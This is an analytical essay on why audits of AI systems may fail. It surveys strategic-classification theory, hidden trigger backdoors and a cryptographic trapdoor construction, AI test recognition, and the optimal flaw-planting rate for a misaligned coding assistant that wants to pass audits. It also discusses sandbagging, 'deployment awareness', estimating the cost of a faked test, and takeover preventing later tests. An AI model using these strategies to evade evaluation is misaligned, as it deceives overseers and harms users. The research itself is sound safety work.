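In a hypothetical version for code audits, half of all programs are visibly flawed, and the other half look sound and are sound. A dishonest assistant can polish a flawed program until it looks sound. An honest assistant can add a formal proof of correctness to a sound program, which nobody can do for a flawed one. No program in the past data comes with a proof, because no earlier rule asked for one. On this data, a rule that accepts every program that looks sound makes no errors. After the auditor publishes that rule, dishonest assistants polish all their flawed programs, and the rule is wrong half the time. A rule that accepts only programs with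 proofs would make no errors, but nothing in the past data favours it, so the auditor can find it only by knowing what each side can do.

Zhang and Conitzer's remedy is to replace each past example with the most favourable thing that its owner could have presented under a given rule, and to count errors after that replacement. The number of examples needed is then of order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

where ε is the tolerated excess over the error rate of the best candidate rule, δ is the probability of failing to achieve this, and d measures how varied the candidate rules are once disguises are taken into account. Technically, d is a *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, show that if each case has at most k disguises, d grows by a factor of roughly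 log k. By this measure strategy is cheap, since going from 10 disguises to 100 only about doubles the factor.

Adaptation adds little difficulty only if the auditor has undisguised examples, which Zhang and Conitzer assume. Cohen and colleagues point out that an auditor who knows the possible disguises can get equivalent information by accepting everyone for a while, because nobody then has a reason to pretend. A bank could do this by approving a batch of small loans, but an AI company would have to release every assistant it was testing, including the dangerous ones. An assistant that expected the company to learn from the trial would also have a reason to keep pretending.

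### How mistakes grow with the number of disguises

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, consider an auditor who has to learn while making real decisions. In each round, the auditor publishes a rule, and an agent arrives and alters its features if that will get it accepted. The auditor sees only the features after any change, makes a decision and then finds out whether it was right. One of the candidate rules would make no mistakes if agents were responding to it, but the auditor doesn't know which. The theorems bound the total number of mistakes, no matter how many agents arrive.

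When the audited party does not adapt, the *halving algorithm* solves this problem with few mistakes. It follows the majority vote of the candidate rules that have not yet made an error. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, and the auditor discards them. With 1,000 candidate rules, the auditor makes at most about 10 mistakes, because 2^10 is 1,024.

Against strategic agents, the same algorithm can err in every round. Suppose there are 100 coding styles and 100 candidate rules, each of which accepts a different style. An honest assistant writes plain code but can convert it to any of the styles. Each dishonest assistant has one style of its own and can change only to plain code. At most one rule accepts any submission, so the majority vote rejects everything. An honest assistant gains nothing by converting its code, so it submits plain code and is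 wrongly rejected. But if the auditor had published any one of the 100 rules alone, the assistant would have switched to the accepted style and passed. The mistake therefore gives the auditor no reason to discard any rule, and the next honest assistant is rejected in the same way.

Ahmadi and colleagues fix this by lowering the bar for acceptance. If each case can take at most Δ other forms, the auditor accepts whatever at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining rules accept. After wrongly accepting an agent, the auditor discards all the rules that accepted it, which are at least that fraction. A wrongly rejected agent must have stayed where it was, since it would have moved if any of its options had been acceptable. Each of its Δ + 1 possible forms therefore had the support of less than 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules, so more than 1/(Δ + 2) of them accept none of these forms. The perfect rule accepts at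 least one, so the auditor can safely discard the others. Every mistake thus removes at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules, and the total number of mistakes is at most

(Δ + 2) ln|H|,

where |H| is the number of candidate rules. With 1,000 rules and 100 disguises per case, this is 102 × 6.908, or about 705.

| Disguises per case | Most mistakes with 1,000 rules | Most mistakes with 1 million rules |
|---|---|---|
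| None | about 10 | about 20 |
| 10 | about 83 | about 166 |
| 100 | about 705 | about 1,410 |
| 1,000 | 999 | about 13,800 |

*The first row uses the halving algorithm. The figure of 999 comes from trying the rules one at a time until each fails, which is better than the biased vote in that case. All other figures use the biased vote.*

No deterministic method avoids the dependence on Δ. In the example with 100 styles, a rule that accepts plain code accepts any dishonest assistant, a rule that accepts some style accepts the dishonest assistant that uses it, and a rule that accepts nothing rejects the honest ones. An adversary who picks the next agent after seeing the rule can therefore always cause a mistake, and each mistake refutes at most one candidate. The auditor has to make at least 99 mistakes, or Δ − 1 in general. Cohen and colleagues later showed that the worst-case number of mistakes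 grows as Δ times the number that the best learner would make if agents did not adapt, so the biased vote is close to the best possible. They also found that the factor drops from Δ to log Δ if the auditor sees each agent's original features before choosing a rule, so most of the extra mistakes come from not seeing those features in time.

Randomisation lowers the limit on the auditor's mistakes, but only until the series of cases gets too long. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) proposes that the auditor usually publish a rule picked at random from the remaining candidates, but occasionally publish one that accepts everyone. Accepting everyone reveals an agent's true features and lets the auditor discard every rule that would have misjudged it. For 1,000 rules and 1,000 cases, the method accepts everyone in about 8% of rounds, and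 the proof implies an average of at most about 160 mistakes. But this limit grows with the square root of the number of cases, and exceeds the biased vote's limit of 705 after roughly 18,000 cases. Hutton and colleagues also prove that in a long enough series, worst-case mistakes grow with Δ at the same rate for randomised learners as for deterministic ones.

If no candidate rule is perfect, theorists instead measure *regret*, which is the auditor's number of mistakes minus the number the best single rule would have made if agents had responded to that rule throughout. Ahmadi and colleagues show that an adversary can make any deterministic learner err in every round while the best rule errs in at most one round in Δ. Hutton and colleagues' randomised method achieves regret of order √(T ln|H|) over T cases, the same order as when agents don't respond strategically. With 1,000 candidate rules,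 that is about 263 extra mistakes in 10,000 cases and about 2,630 in a million, before constant factors, so the extra error per case shrinks towards zero. To achieve this, the auditor must be willing to publish rules outside the candidate list, such as the one that accepts everyone.

### Unknown disguises and secret rules

So far the auditor has known which disguises are possible. Cohen and colleagues also study an auditor who has only a list of possible sets of disguises, one of which is correct, but who sees each agent's features both before and after the agent alters them. The additional mistakes from not knowing the correct set grow with the logarithm of the list's length, so even a list of a million possibilities adds a modest number.

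The auditor can make many more mistakes if every agent has its own private set of disguises. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) constructs cases in which the number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidate rules, even though the auditor sees the original features before choosing a rule. With 1,000 rules, the auditor makes on the order of 1,000 mistakes instead of 10, and does little better than by trying the rules one by one. The number of mistakes is logarithmic again if agents can only move a limited distance from their original features and the auditor sees those features first, even if the distance varies between agents and the auditor doesn't know it. Auditing an AI is probably closer to the case with private disguises, since nobody has a complete list of the ways a capable system could hide a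 flaw in code.

Keeping the detector secret can make it harder to learn. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) assume that agents cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past rules, as applicants do when they study last year's admission cutoffs. The biased vote relied on rejected agents staying where they were, since they could see that moving was pointless. An agent that has to guess may move anyway, so the auditor can't tell where it started. In the worst case, secrecy multiplies a deterministic learner's mistakes by the number of different originals that could have produced the same appearance, or by 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ is 0.9. Here γ is the weight that agents give to each older rule relative to the next newer one.

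Ahmadi and colleagues also found that, with randomised rules, the auditor's regret per case can shrink to zero if agents see which rule the auditor has drawn, but not if they know only the probabilities. An open round reveals true features only if the agent knows the round is open. These results concern the worst case for an auditor who is still learning, and secrecy could still help one who already has a good detector.

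### Retraining until the detector settles

Organisations often respond to adaptation by retraining: they deploy a model, collect the resulting data, fit a new model and repeat. Performative prediction analyses this loop using a distribution map, which gives the data that each model would produce if deployed. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error on the data resulting from its own deployment.

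They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and a model with a single parameter θ predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so the prediction shifts the chance of heads by an amount that depends on ε. If μ and ε are both 0.2, retraining repeatedly from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable value of μ/(1 − ε), which is 0.25. The average squared error at that value is 0.1875. The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third, with an error of 0.1833. The error is lower because the model makes the coin more predictable, even though it overstates the coin's bias.

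The gap is small in this example but can be as large as possible in an audit. If the auditor accepts every program that looks sound, then after the dishonest assistants have responded, half of those programs are flawed, and no rule fitted to them can do better than chance. The useless rule is therefore stable, and an auditor who kept retraining on that data might never discover the rule that requires proofs. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that checking whether a model is stable requires only the data from that model, but confirming that it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model, each on its own data.

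Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the response is mild enough. The distribution map is *ε-sensitive* if changing the model's parameters by a distance r moves the data by at most εr, as measured by the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Let β limit how fast the gradient of the loss changes, and let γ now stand for the minimum curvature of the loss. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the process converges whenever

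εβ < γ.

If the ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models lie close together. This result does not apply to the code example, because acceptance is all or nothing and a small change in the rule can make every dishonest assistant change its behaviour at once. The basic theory also assumes that the environment responds only to the currently deployed model, not to earlier ones.

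Each round of retraining uses a finite sample, so the auditor deploys a slightly wrong model, which shifts the next round's data and therefore the next model. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* that, despite these errors, the estimate after a fixed number of rounds is approximately normal and its confidence region shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of observations per round. An earlier bound by Perdomo and colleagues shrank only as n^(−1/m) for data with m dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the error would require 1,024 times as many observations under the earlier bound, but only four times as many under the newer result.

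The inherited errors do make the region wider. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity: From Policy Feedback to Self-Evolving Systems*, give a formula for the variance, which for a single parameter is

Vₜ₊₁ = g²Vₜ + σ².

Here Vₜ/n is the variance of the estimate after t rounds, σ² is the contribution from fresh sampling, and g is how far the next model moves when the current one moves by one unit. If g and σ² stay constant and g is below 1, V settles at σ²/(1 − g²). For the coin, g is 0.2 and the variance rises by only 4%. In a simulated lending market with strong feedback, Gao and colleagues measured a g of about 0.57, which raises the variance by almost half. At that g, a 95% confidence interval that ignores the error inherited from earlier rounds should contain the true value about 89% of the time. In 10,000 simulated runs, such intervals contained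 it 88.8% of the time, and the corrected intervals did so 94.7% of the time.

An auditor who stopped after the first round would do far worse. In the same market, first-round intervals contained the stable value only 4.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues also tested a program that learns when to switch a small language model between a fast and a slow mode, and whose choices determine the answers it learns from. Feedback was weaker there, and first-round intervals contained the stable value 84.9% of the time. The correction requires an estimate of how much the data change when the model changes. An auditor who doesn't already know this can estimate it by deploying slightly altered versions of the model and comparing the results.

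### From many cases to a single system

A limit on mistakes does not ensure that an auditor judges any particular system correctly. Suppose a regulator judges 10,000 assistants, of which 100 are dishonest, and the limit is 705 mistakes. The regulator could approve all 100 dishonest assistants and stay well under the limit, so the audit's power over the whole series could be zero. The limit guarantees only that mistakes eventually stop, and it relies on the regulator finding out after each decision whether it was right. A company may never learn that an assistant planted a flaw, whereas a bank eventually learns whether a borrower has defaulted.

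Low regret has a similar weakness, because it compares the auditor only with the best candidate rule. If every candidate rule would pass a certain dishonest assistant, an auditor with zero regret passes it too. A narrow confidence region means that the auditor knows the detector's settings precisely. For the rule that accepts whatever looks sound, more data would improve the estimate of the share of programs that look sound, but the rule would still accept every flawed one.

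The theorems also rely on having many agents, each concerned only with its own case. In a large population, sudden changes by individuals can average out into the smooth response that retraining needs, but a single AI system can change its behaviour all at once. The same system may also face the auditor repeatedly, so it could gain by misleading the auditor early on.

However much an auditor learns, they can do no better than the best test available to someone who knew the honest behaviour and the disguises from the start. The power of that test against a given system depends on the directed total variation distance, and if that distance is zero, learning from other systems cannot help.

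## The case that an AI which recognises tests cannot be caught by more of them

An AI system that recognises every test can reduce the directed distance to zero by behaving honestly in the tests, and it need not disguise what it does in use. Kovařík and colleagues model this case by letting the coding assistant choose one rate of planting flaws for tests and another for real tasks. A misaligned assistant plants a flaw in every real task and none in the tests. It is certain to pass the audit, as an honest assistant is, so the probability the company assigns to misalignment stays at 50% however many tests it runs.

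This conclusion assumes that the assistant cares only about what happens after its release. It also concerns the assistant's intentions, not its ability. An assistant that writes secure code in a test has shown that it can do so, which is useful to a company worried about incompetence. But a bad result doesn't show that the assistant lacks the ability, because it may be *sandbagging*, or underperforming on purpose.

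Developers often respond to such worries by testing harder. Red-teaming, for example, relies on a wide enough range of prompts eventually revealing rare failures. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, objects that a capable system can make its failures depend on whatever distinguishes tests from real use, such as prompt structure, available tools or small quirks of formatting. Weak cues could be enough for the system to tell the two apart, because it can combine many of them over a long interaction. Harder and more varied tests may then only shift the misbehaviour to situations that look like real use.

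### How rare triggers limit an audit

Srivastava gives a precise version of this claim. An unsafe model misbehaves only on certain *trigger* inputs and otherwise gives the same output as a safe model. Triggers make up at most a share ε of the test inputs and at least a share δ of the inputs in real use. L is the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor draws m test inputs at random to estimate the model's average loss in real use.

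Suppose a dishonest coding assistant plants a flaw whenever a task includes a customer's live passwords, and never otherwise. Half of real tasks include them, but only one test in 10,000 does. Then δ is 0.5, ε is 0.0001 and L is 1. The auditor has to work out whether it is facing this assistant, which plants flaws in half of its real tasks, or a safe one, which plants none.

In a single test, the two assistants' results can differ only if the input is a trigger, so the total variation distance between those results is at most ε. If both take the same m tests, their records are identical unless a trigger appears, and the chance that none appears is at least (1 − ε)^m. The distance between the two records is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)^m.

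Their losses in use differ by at least δL. Any estimate falls on one side or the other of the midpoint between the two losses, and an estimate on the wrong side is off by at least δL/2. If the two assistants are equally likely, even the best rule lands on the wrong side with probability (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the distance between the records. This is at least (1 − ε)^m/2. Multiplying the size of the error by its probability gives an average error of at least

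(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

With 1,000 tests, the auditor's estimate of the flaw rate in the example is off by at least 11 percentage points on average. With 10,000 tests, this lower bound falls to 4.6 points. If the live passwords never appear in a test, ε is zero and the bound stays at 12.5 points for any number of tests. The true minimum in that case is 25 points, twice the bound, because an auditor with no information can do no better than guess the midpoint.

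The auditor needs about ln(1/η)/ε tests to see at least one trigger with probability 1 − η. This is the earlier formula for unmistakable misbehaviour with ε in place of p. In the example, that is about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance and 46,000 for a 99% chance. The harm a model does in real use depends on δ, which doesn't appear in the formula, so a model that does harm in half of its real tasks can be as hard to catch as one that almost never does.

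These bounds apply to an auditor who draws inputs from a fixed test set. Srivastava also considers an adaptive auditor, who can submit any input and choose each one in light of the earlier answers. To defeat this auditor, the proof scatters the triggers over all possible inputs with a random hash function, so that every new input is a trigger with probability ε regardless of what the auditor has learned. The chance of finding one in m tests is then at most mε, and in the worst case the average error is at least

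(εL/4)(1 − mε).

For the same ε and 1,000 tests, this bound is about 0.002 percentage points, compared with 11 for the auditor with a fixed test set. The bound is weak because randomly scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in real use as in tests, so the unsafe model does little harm. Triggers can be common in real use and still escape an auditor who can submit anything only if real use contains something the auditor cannot produce.

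Cryptography can hide the inputs that trigger misbehaviour from auditors. A *trapdoor one-way function* is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. In Srivastava's construction, each input is a pair of strings, x and π, and the model misbehaves if applying the function to π gives x. If the strings are 128 bits long, a random pair has about a 3 in 10^39 chance of being a trigger. Someone with the key can calculate a matching π for any x, so every input in real use can be a trigger. Without the key, an auditor with any realistic amount of computing time cannot tell the model from a safe one noticeably better than by guessing.

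The construction fails if the auditor can compute the function in the forward direction, because the auditor could then pick any π, calculate the matching x and submit the pair. Someone in deployment must also hold and use the key, which is plausible for a saboteur but not for ordinary customers. Srivastava notes that the bounds describe worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models hide their behaviour this way. Srivastava also notes that the cryptographic assumptions are standard but unproven. The limits apply only to black-box testing, so they don't constrain an auditor who can examine the model's internals.

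### When the AI recognises some of the tests

Few people expect an AI to recognise every test. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, but this doesn't show how many tests a system recognises. Let the *test recognition rate* s be the share of tests that the AI identifies as tests and therefore passes. If it misbehaves at its usual rate p in all other tests, its misbehaviour rate over the whole audit is p(1 − s).

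For unmistakable misbehaviour, the number of tests is inversely proportional to this rate, so recognition multiplies it by

1/(1 − s).

For deniable misbehaviour, the number depends on the square of the excess over the honest error rate. Recognition shrinks the excess by a factor of 1 − s, so it multiplies the number of tests by about

1/(1 − s)².

| Share of tests recognised | Tests needed if the flaws are unmistakable | Tests needed if they hide among honest errors at 1% |
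|---|---|---|
| None | 2,995 | about 112,000 |
| 50% | 5,990 | about 439,000 |
| 90% | 29,956 | about 10.8 million |
| 99% | 299,572 | about 1.07 billion |
| All | no number suffices | no number suffices |

*The assistant deliberately plants flaws in 0.1% of the tasks that it does not recognise as tests. All figures are for 95% power; the right-hand column also allows 5% false alarms.*

The right-hand column assumes that the assistant makes the usual number of honest errors in the tests it recognises, but it could avoid detection better by being unusually careful in them. If it recognises one test in 11 and writes flawless code in those, it can have a flaw rate of 1.1% in the others and still match an honest assistant's overall rate of 1%. An auditor who only counts flaws then can't tell the two apart at any sample size, although comparing different kinds of test might still expose the dishonest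 one.

Recognition is also unlikely to be independent across tests. Tests often share templates, invented company names and phrasing, so an assistant that recognises one test from a template will probably recognise the others. Suppose an audit uses ten independent templates and the assistant has a 90% chance of recognising each. The chance that it recognises all ten, and so behaves perfectly throughout the audit, is 0.9^10, or 35%. The audit's power therefore can't exceed 65%, even if the auditor writes a million tests from each template. With only one template, the ceiling is 10%. To reach 95% power, the auditor needs at least 29 templates, or 299 if the assistant has a 99% chance of recognising each.

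### More tests of the same kind, and better-chosen tests

If an AI recognises a test template, ten thousand tests from that template are no more useful than one. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the general principle as a theorem. If two models behave identically in every interaction an evaluation can include, they produce the same distribution of results, so no amount of data from that evaluation can tell them apart.

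In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an agent must cross a grid containing deadly lava. The auditor tests it on 1,000 layouts, all with visible guardrails along the bridge. In use, half of the layouts have no guardrails. An agent that stays on the bridge only when it sees guardrails passes every test, then walks into the lava when they are missing. More layouts with guardrails would not reveal the problem, but a few without them would.

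The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, since one of them is that a model exists with the same behaviour in tests and different behaviour elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro describes it as a conditional limit and not a universal impossibility. To show that such models can exist in practice, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight language model, to comply when its instructions explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently in equivalent situations without the signal. Ordinary supervised training was enough to produce this behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show how often it arises when nobody trains for it.

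Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study whether an auditor can overcome the problem by choosing tests more cleverly. They consider an online platform that knows which questions the auditor asked. After the audit, the platform may replace its model with any other that gives the same answers to those questions, because the auditor could notice a changed answer by asking again. An auditor faces the same problem with an AI that behaves well on an audit's exact inputs and differently elsewhere.

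The auditor wants to know the model's *demographic parity*, which is the difference between the rates at which it gives two groups a favourable decision. This difference can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of width 2. Godinot and colleagues prove that, if the platform's models can fit any pattern of answers whatsoever, the range of values still possible after the audit has a width of

2 − (a + b),

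where a and b are the shares of each group's possible inputs that the auditor tested. Testing 10% of both groups leaves a width of 1.8, and testing 90% leaves 0.2. The width depends on how many inputs the auditor tests and not on which ones, because an answer to one question places no constraint on the answers to others. No strategy can therefore beat random sampling, even one that adapts to the answers. The possible inputs to a coding assistant are so numerous that any feasible audit would cover almost none of them.

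Real models can't fit every pattern, so Godinot and colleagues also examine a model that memorises a limited number of answers and returns 0 for everything else. With 1,000 possible inputs and room for 500 answers, even the best choice of 300 tests only just reduces the width to 1. With 100 tests, careful selection has no advantage over random sampling once the model can memorise more than 70% of the inputs. The paper's experiments used linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees on three datasets about students, criminal defendants and incomes. On each dataset, more flexible models left more room for manipulation after a random audit of 10% of the data. The width came close to 2 on the student and income data, but the effect was weaker on the defendant data. The experiments didn't include language models.

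Random sampling can still measure the model that a platform is using now, but it can't guarantee much about a replacement that could be almost anything. Limiting the replacement restores some of the audit's value. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) considers an owner who tells the auditor which class of models it may switch to. The auditor then looks for models in that class with the same level of fairness as the current one. The number of samples needed depends on how complex the class is with respect to fairness, and the auditor doesn't have to reconstruct the whole model. When an AI changes its behaviour on its own, nobody can declare such a class.

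Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks a similar question about models that may have memorised the test questions during training. An auditor who sees only the model's answers to those questions can estimate its performance in use only if a fairly small set of inputs accounts for most of that use. For example, many customers will ask a transit company's chatbot how much a monthly pass costs, so it doesn't matter whether the chatbot has memorised the answer, as long as it is right. Similarly, 10,000 different words make up nearly 93% of a 4.2-billion-word collection from Reddit, so an auditor could check a text-to-speech system on a moderate vocabulary. Programming tasks are more varied, so a model's score on a benchmark it has memorised is little evidence of how well it will do on new tasks.

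Talwar's remedy is to give the auditor fresh inputs and let it ask the model more questions. For some tasks, the auditor doesn't need to know the correct answers. If they form a linear function f, for example, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The auditor can pick r at random, subtract the model's answer at r from its answer at x + r, and check whether the result matches its answer at x. This works only if the model is right on most random inputs, and most programming tasks lack this kind of structure. Fresh inputs defeat an AI that recognises particular questions, but an AI that recognises the style in which auditors write questions can still tell that it is being tested.

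### Recognising real use

An AI can evade tests without recognising any of them if it sometimes recognises real use. Kovařík and colleagues show this with an assistant that occasionally sees conclusive evidence of whether it is in a test or in real use. Suppose this evidence appears in a share q of real tasks and never in tests, and the assistant gains nothing from behaving well in real use. When it sees the evidence, it can safely plant a flaw. In all other tasks, it plants one with some probability r, which it must choose without knowing whether it is in a test.

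If the company runs N tests, the assistant passes them all with probability (1 − r)^N and then plants a flaw in a share q + (1 − q)r of real tasks. Its expected gain is proportional to the product of the two. Raising r slightly above zero adds flaws in use but makes failing the audit more likely, so it increases the expected gain only if q is less than 1/(N + 1). With 1,000 tests, if at least one real task in 1,001 contains the evidence, the assistant does best to behave perfectly whenever it is unsure. It is then certain to pass, and if exactly one real task in 1,001 contains the evidence, it plants about ten flaws in 10,000 uses. The earlier assistant, which could never tell tests from use, planted about as many if it passed, but the company caught it 63% of the time.

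More tests make this worse for the company in one respect. With 10,000 tests, perfect behaviour becomes the best choice even if only one real task in 10,001 contains the evidence. The situation is reversed if tests often show signs of being tests and real tasks never show signs of being real. A task with no sign of being a test is then the assistant's best opportunity to misbehave, so it may do so, and the tests it fails to recognise can catch it.

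Santos-Grueiro gives a limit on how different an AI's behaviour in tests and in use can be. Let I be the mutual information between the situation (test or use) and what the AI observes, measured with natural logarithms. If tests and real tasks are equally common, the total variation distance between its behaviour in the two is at most

√(2I).

An AI whose observations let it guess its situation correctly 60% of the time, with equal accuracy for tests and real tasks, has an I of about 0.020. It can misbehave at most 20 percentage points more often in use than in tests. It also can't misbehave in use without sometimes doing so in tests, which is some comfort to an auditor. But conclusive evidence that a task is real, if it appears in 1% of real tasks and never in tests, has an I of only about 0.0035, about a sixth as much information, yet lets the AI misbehave in 1% of its real tasks without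 ever failing a test.

The blog post *deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* (2026) bases its argument on this asymmetry. *Evaluation awareness* is the ability to recognise a test as a test, and *deployment awareness* is the ability to recognise real use as real. An AI that misbehaves unless it notices a test needs almost perfect evaluation awareness to avoid being caught. If it recognises each of 1,000 tests with an independent probability of 99%, its chance of recognising them all is about 1 in 23,000. An AI that behaves well unless it is confident that its situation is real needs no evaluation awareness. It gives up many opportunities to misbehave, but it may accept this if a few recognisable ones are valuable enough.

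The recognition rate s is therefore an incomplete measure of the danger. For an AI with this cautious strategy, both s and the power of the audit could be zero. A commenter on the post objects that deployment awareness is too narrow as well, since what matters to a scheming AI is whether it can get away with a particular action. For example, a model might reason that a copy of it probably runs at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, and misbehave only when it seems to be running there. Researchers could show that a model generally can't tell tests from real use and still miss this behaviour.

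### The cost of faking a situation

An AI needs some way to become confident that its situation is real. In the companion post *If this were a test, how much would it cost?* (2026), Vojta and Tomáš suggest that it could estimate how much an evaluator would have had to spend to stage the situation. If the estimate is more than any likely evaluator would spend, the situation is probably real. They assume the AI is capable, misaligned and strategic, and knows roughly how its developers test and use it.

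Some situations obviously take little time or money to fake. A tester needs about a minute to type that they control a country's nuclear arsenal and ask whether to use it to make the AI ruler of the world. Running a known benchmark might cost a few hundred dollars. A cautious AI would behave well in both cases, even if it thought the opportunity might be genuine.

At the other extreme, an AI might be carrying out cyber espionage with unrestricted internet access, or helping a leading laboratory develop its next model. A fake version would need large amounts of private data, including internal messages, research records and working passwords. Each detail would have to agree with all the others and with what the AI already knows. The AI can choose at random what to inspect, so the evaluator would have to prepare everything it might look at, and the AI needs to find only a few contradictions.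 Vojta and Tomáš therefore expect the difficulty of faking a situation to grow faster than the difficulty of spotting a fake.

Even the date is hard to fake when the AI being tested has internet access. An evaluator could replace every mention of it, but the AI could still tell from shops advertising Christmas goods that it wasn't summer. Some websites also publish cryptographic timestamps, which are practically impossible to forge.

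The post's central claim is that such situations are bound to arise where mistakes matter most. Companies develop powerful AI to use it, and important work usually requires a lot of real information. An AI could anticipate this and behave well until then. If so, passing every test before release would give no evidence of what it would do when the stakes are highest.

Vojta and Tomáš call this a conjecture and say that they have no formal proof. A proof would need rigorous measures of a task's complexity and of how the effort of testing grows with it, and neither exists yet. To find out whether a model would sabotage AI research at a laboratory, an outside academic would have to invent the laboratory's data, but the laboratory could use its own. Vojta and Tomáš consider tests that use real data the most promising countermeasure. The evaluator still has to prevent the AI's actions from having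 real consequences, and the precautions can reveal the test. In their example, a researcher reuses a real grant proposal to test whether a model would sabotage it, and the model notices that the deadline has passed.

Withholding information during tests doesn't help by itself. If the AI has internet access only in real use, it can infer from that access that the situation is real. A developer could impose the same restrictions in both settings, but an AI can't do someone's taxes without knowing their income. Vojta and Tomáš also doubt that developers would keep such restrictions for the most important work.

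One commenter suggests that the test might take place much later than it appears to. An evaluator in 2032 might be able to simulate 2026 with few resources, generating the surroundings as needed and rewinding whenever the AI noticed a contradiction. Vojta agrees that this is possible in principle, but expects that in a complex situation the evaluator would have to rewind constantly and would end up building much of the environment anyway. An AI could still rule out a test run around the apparent date. The sequel adds that the prospect of a future, well-aligned AI running elaborate tests should not deter a misaligned one, because a successful takeover would prevent anyone from running them.

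The strategy can also fail if the AI underestimates what an evaluator will spend, because it may then misbehave in a test and be caught. Kovařík and colleagues say the evidence that testing will eventually stop working on very capable systems is far from conclusive, and they warn against treating results about simple models as results about reality.

The cost argument is weakest for everyday work. A company that tests a coding assistant can cheaply replay its customers' real requests. Vojta and Tomáš expect tests to remain affordable mainly where failures are unpleasant but recoverable.

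## The case that tests still constrain an AI that cannot recognise them

If a company replays its customers' real requests as tests, an assistant cannot tell the tests from real use. It has to handle each kind of request the same way in both, so the more often it plans to misbehave, the less likely the company is to release it. On this view, tests constrain even an AI that knows exactly how the audit works and responds to it perfectly.

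### Imperfect recall

Realistic tasks alone do not hide a test, because an assistant that remembered completing 1,000 tests would know that task 1,001 was real. Game theorists say that an agent has *imperfect recall* if it forgets information it once had. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the testing of AI agents in simulation as an example. For a test to stay hidden, the AI has to be *absentminded*, a specific form of imperfect recall in which it can't tell whether it has been in the same situation before.

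A developer can make an AI forget a test. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) mentions two ways to do this: running many identical copies in parallel, or resetting the system to the same starting state before every task. If the tests also resemble the AI's usual surroundings, the AI can be fundamentally uncertain whether it is in a simulation, as *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out.

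Absentminded agents often do best by acting at random. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses up to three times whether to continue or exit. It earns 10 if it exits on the third occasion, 1 if it never exits, and nothing if it exits earlier. An agent that could count would continue twice and then exit. An absentminded one earns nothing if it always exits and 1 if it always continues. If it instead continues with probability c each time, it earns 10c²(1 − c) + c³ on average, which reaches a maximum of 1.83 when c is 20/27, or about 74%. Similarly, a misaligned assistant would like to behave well in every test and misbehave straight afterwards, but it doesn't know when the tests have ended.

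An absentminded agent may also want to abandon its plan partway through, even if the plan was the best available at the start. Whether it does depends on how it forms beliefs about where it is and how it evaluates its options. Chen and colleagues consider only AIs that stick to the best initial plan, because they are interested in the most capable opponents.

### The best rate of misbehaviour

Kovařík and colleagues apply this idea to the company with 1,000 tests and 10,000 real tasks, which releases the assistant only if it finds no flaws. A misaligned assistant chooses a probability p of planting a flaw and applies it independently to every task. It gains 1 for each flaw it plants in real use. Suppose for now that it gains nothing from writing secure code and nothing if the company never releases it. With N tests, its expected gain is

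(1 − p)^N × 10,000p.

The first factor is the chance of passing and the second is the number of flaws it plants if it passes. Raising p slightly increases the second factor in proportion to 1/p and reduces the first in proportion to N/(1 − p). The assistant does best when these are equal, which happens at

p = 1/(N + 1).

Its chance of passing is then (N/(N + 1))^N. With 1,000 tests, this gives the 37% chance of escape and the ten or so flaws already mentioned. An assistant with a fixed rate of 1% would plant 100 flaws if it passed, but it would almost never pass. On average it would plant about 0.004 flaws, compared with 3.7 for the strategic assistant.

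The audit's power is 50% with a single test, 61% with ten and never more than about 63%. A clean audit lowers the company's probability that the AI is misaligned from 50% to 27%, and further tests leave it at 27%. In the naïve safety case, a clean audit lowers it to less than 1 in 20,000.

The tests do reduce the harm, because an assistant that passes them will plant only 10,000/(N + 1) flaws. For a company that cares more about its customers' security than about the assistant's motives, this may be the more important result.

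### What the assistant thinks of honest work

The 63% ceiling holds only if the assistant is exactly indifferent between doing honest work and staying unreleased. Kovařík and colleagues give a more general formula, in which u is the assistant's gain from writing secure code in a real task:

p = 1 − N / ((N + 1)(1 − u)).

If u is at least 1/(N + 1), the formula gives zero or less, and the assistant never plants a flaw. With 1,000 tests, the assistant only has to value an honest task at a thousandth of a planted flaw, because a single flaw planted during testing would lose it all 10,000 of the tasks that follow.

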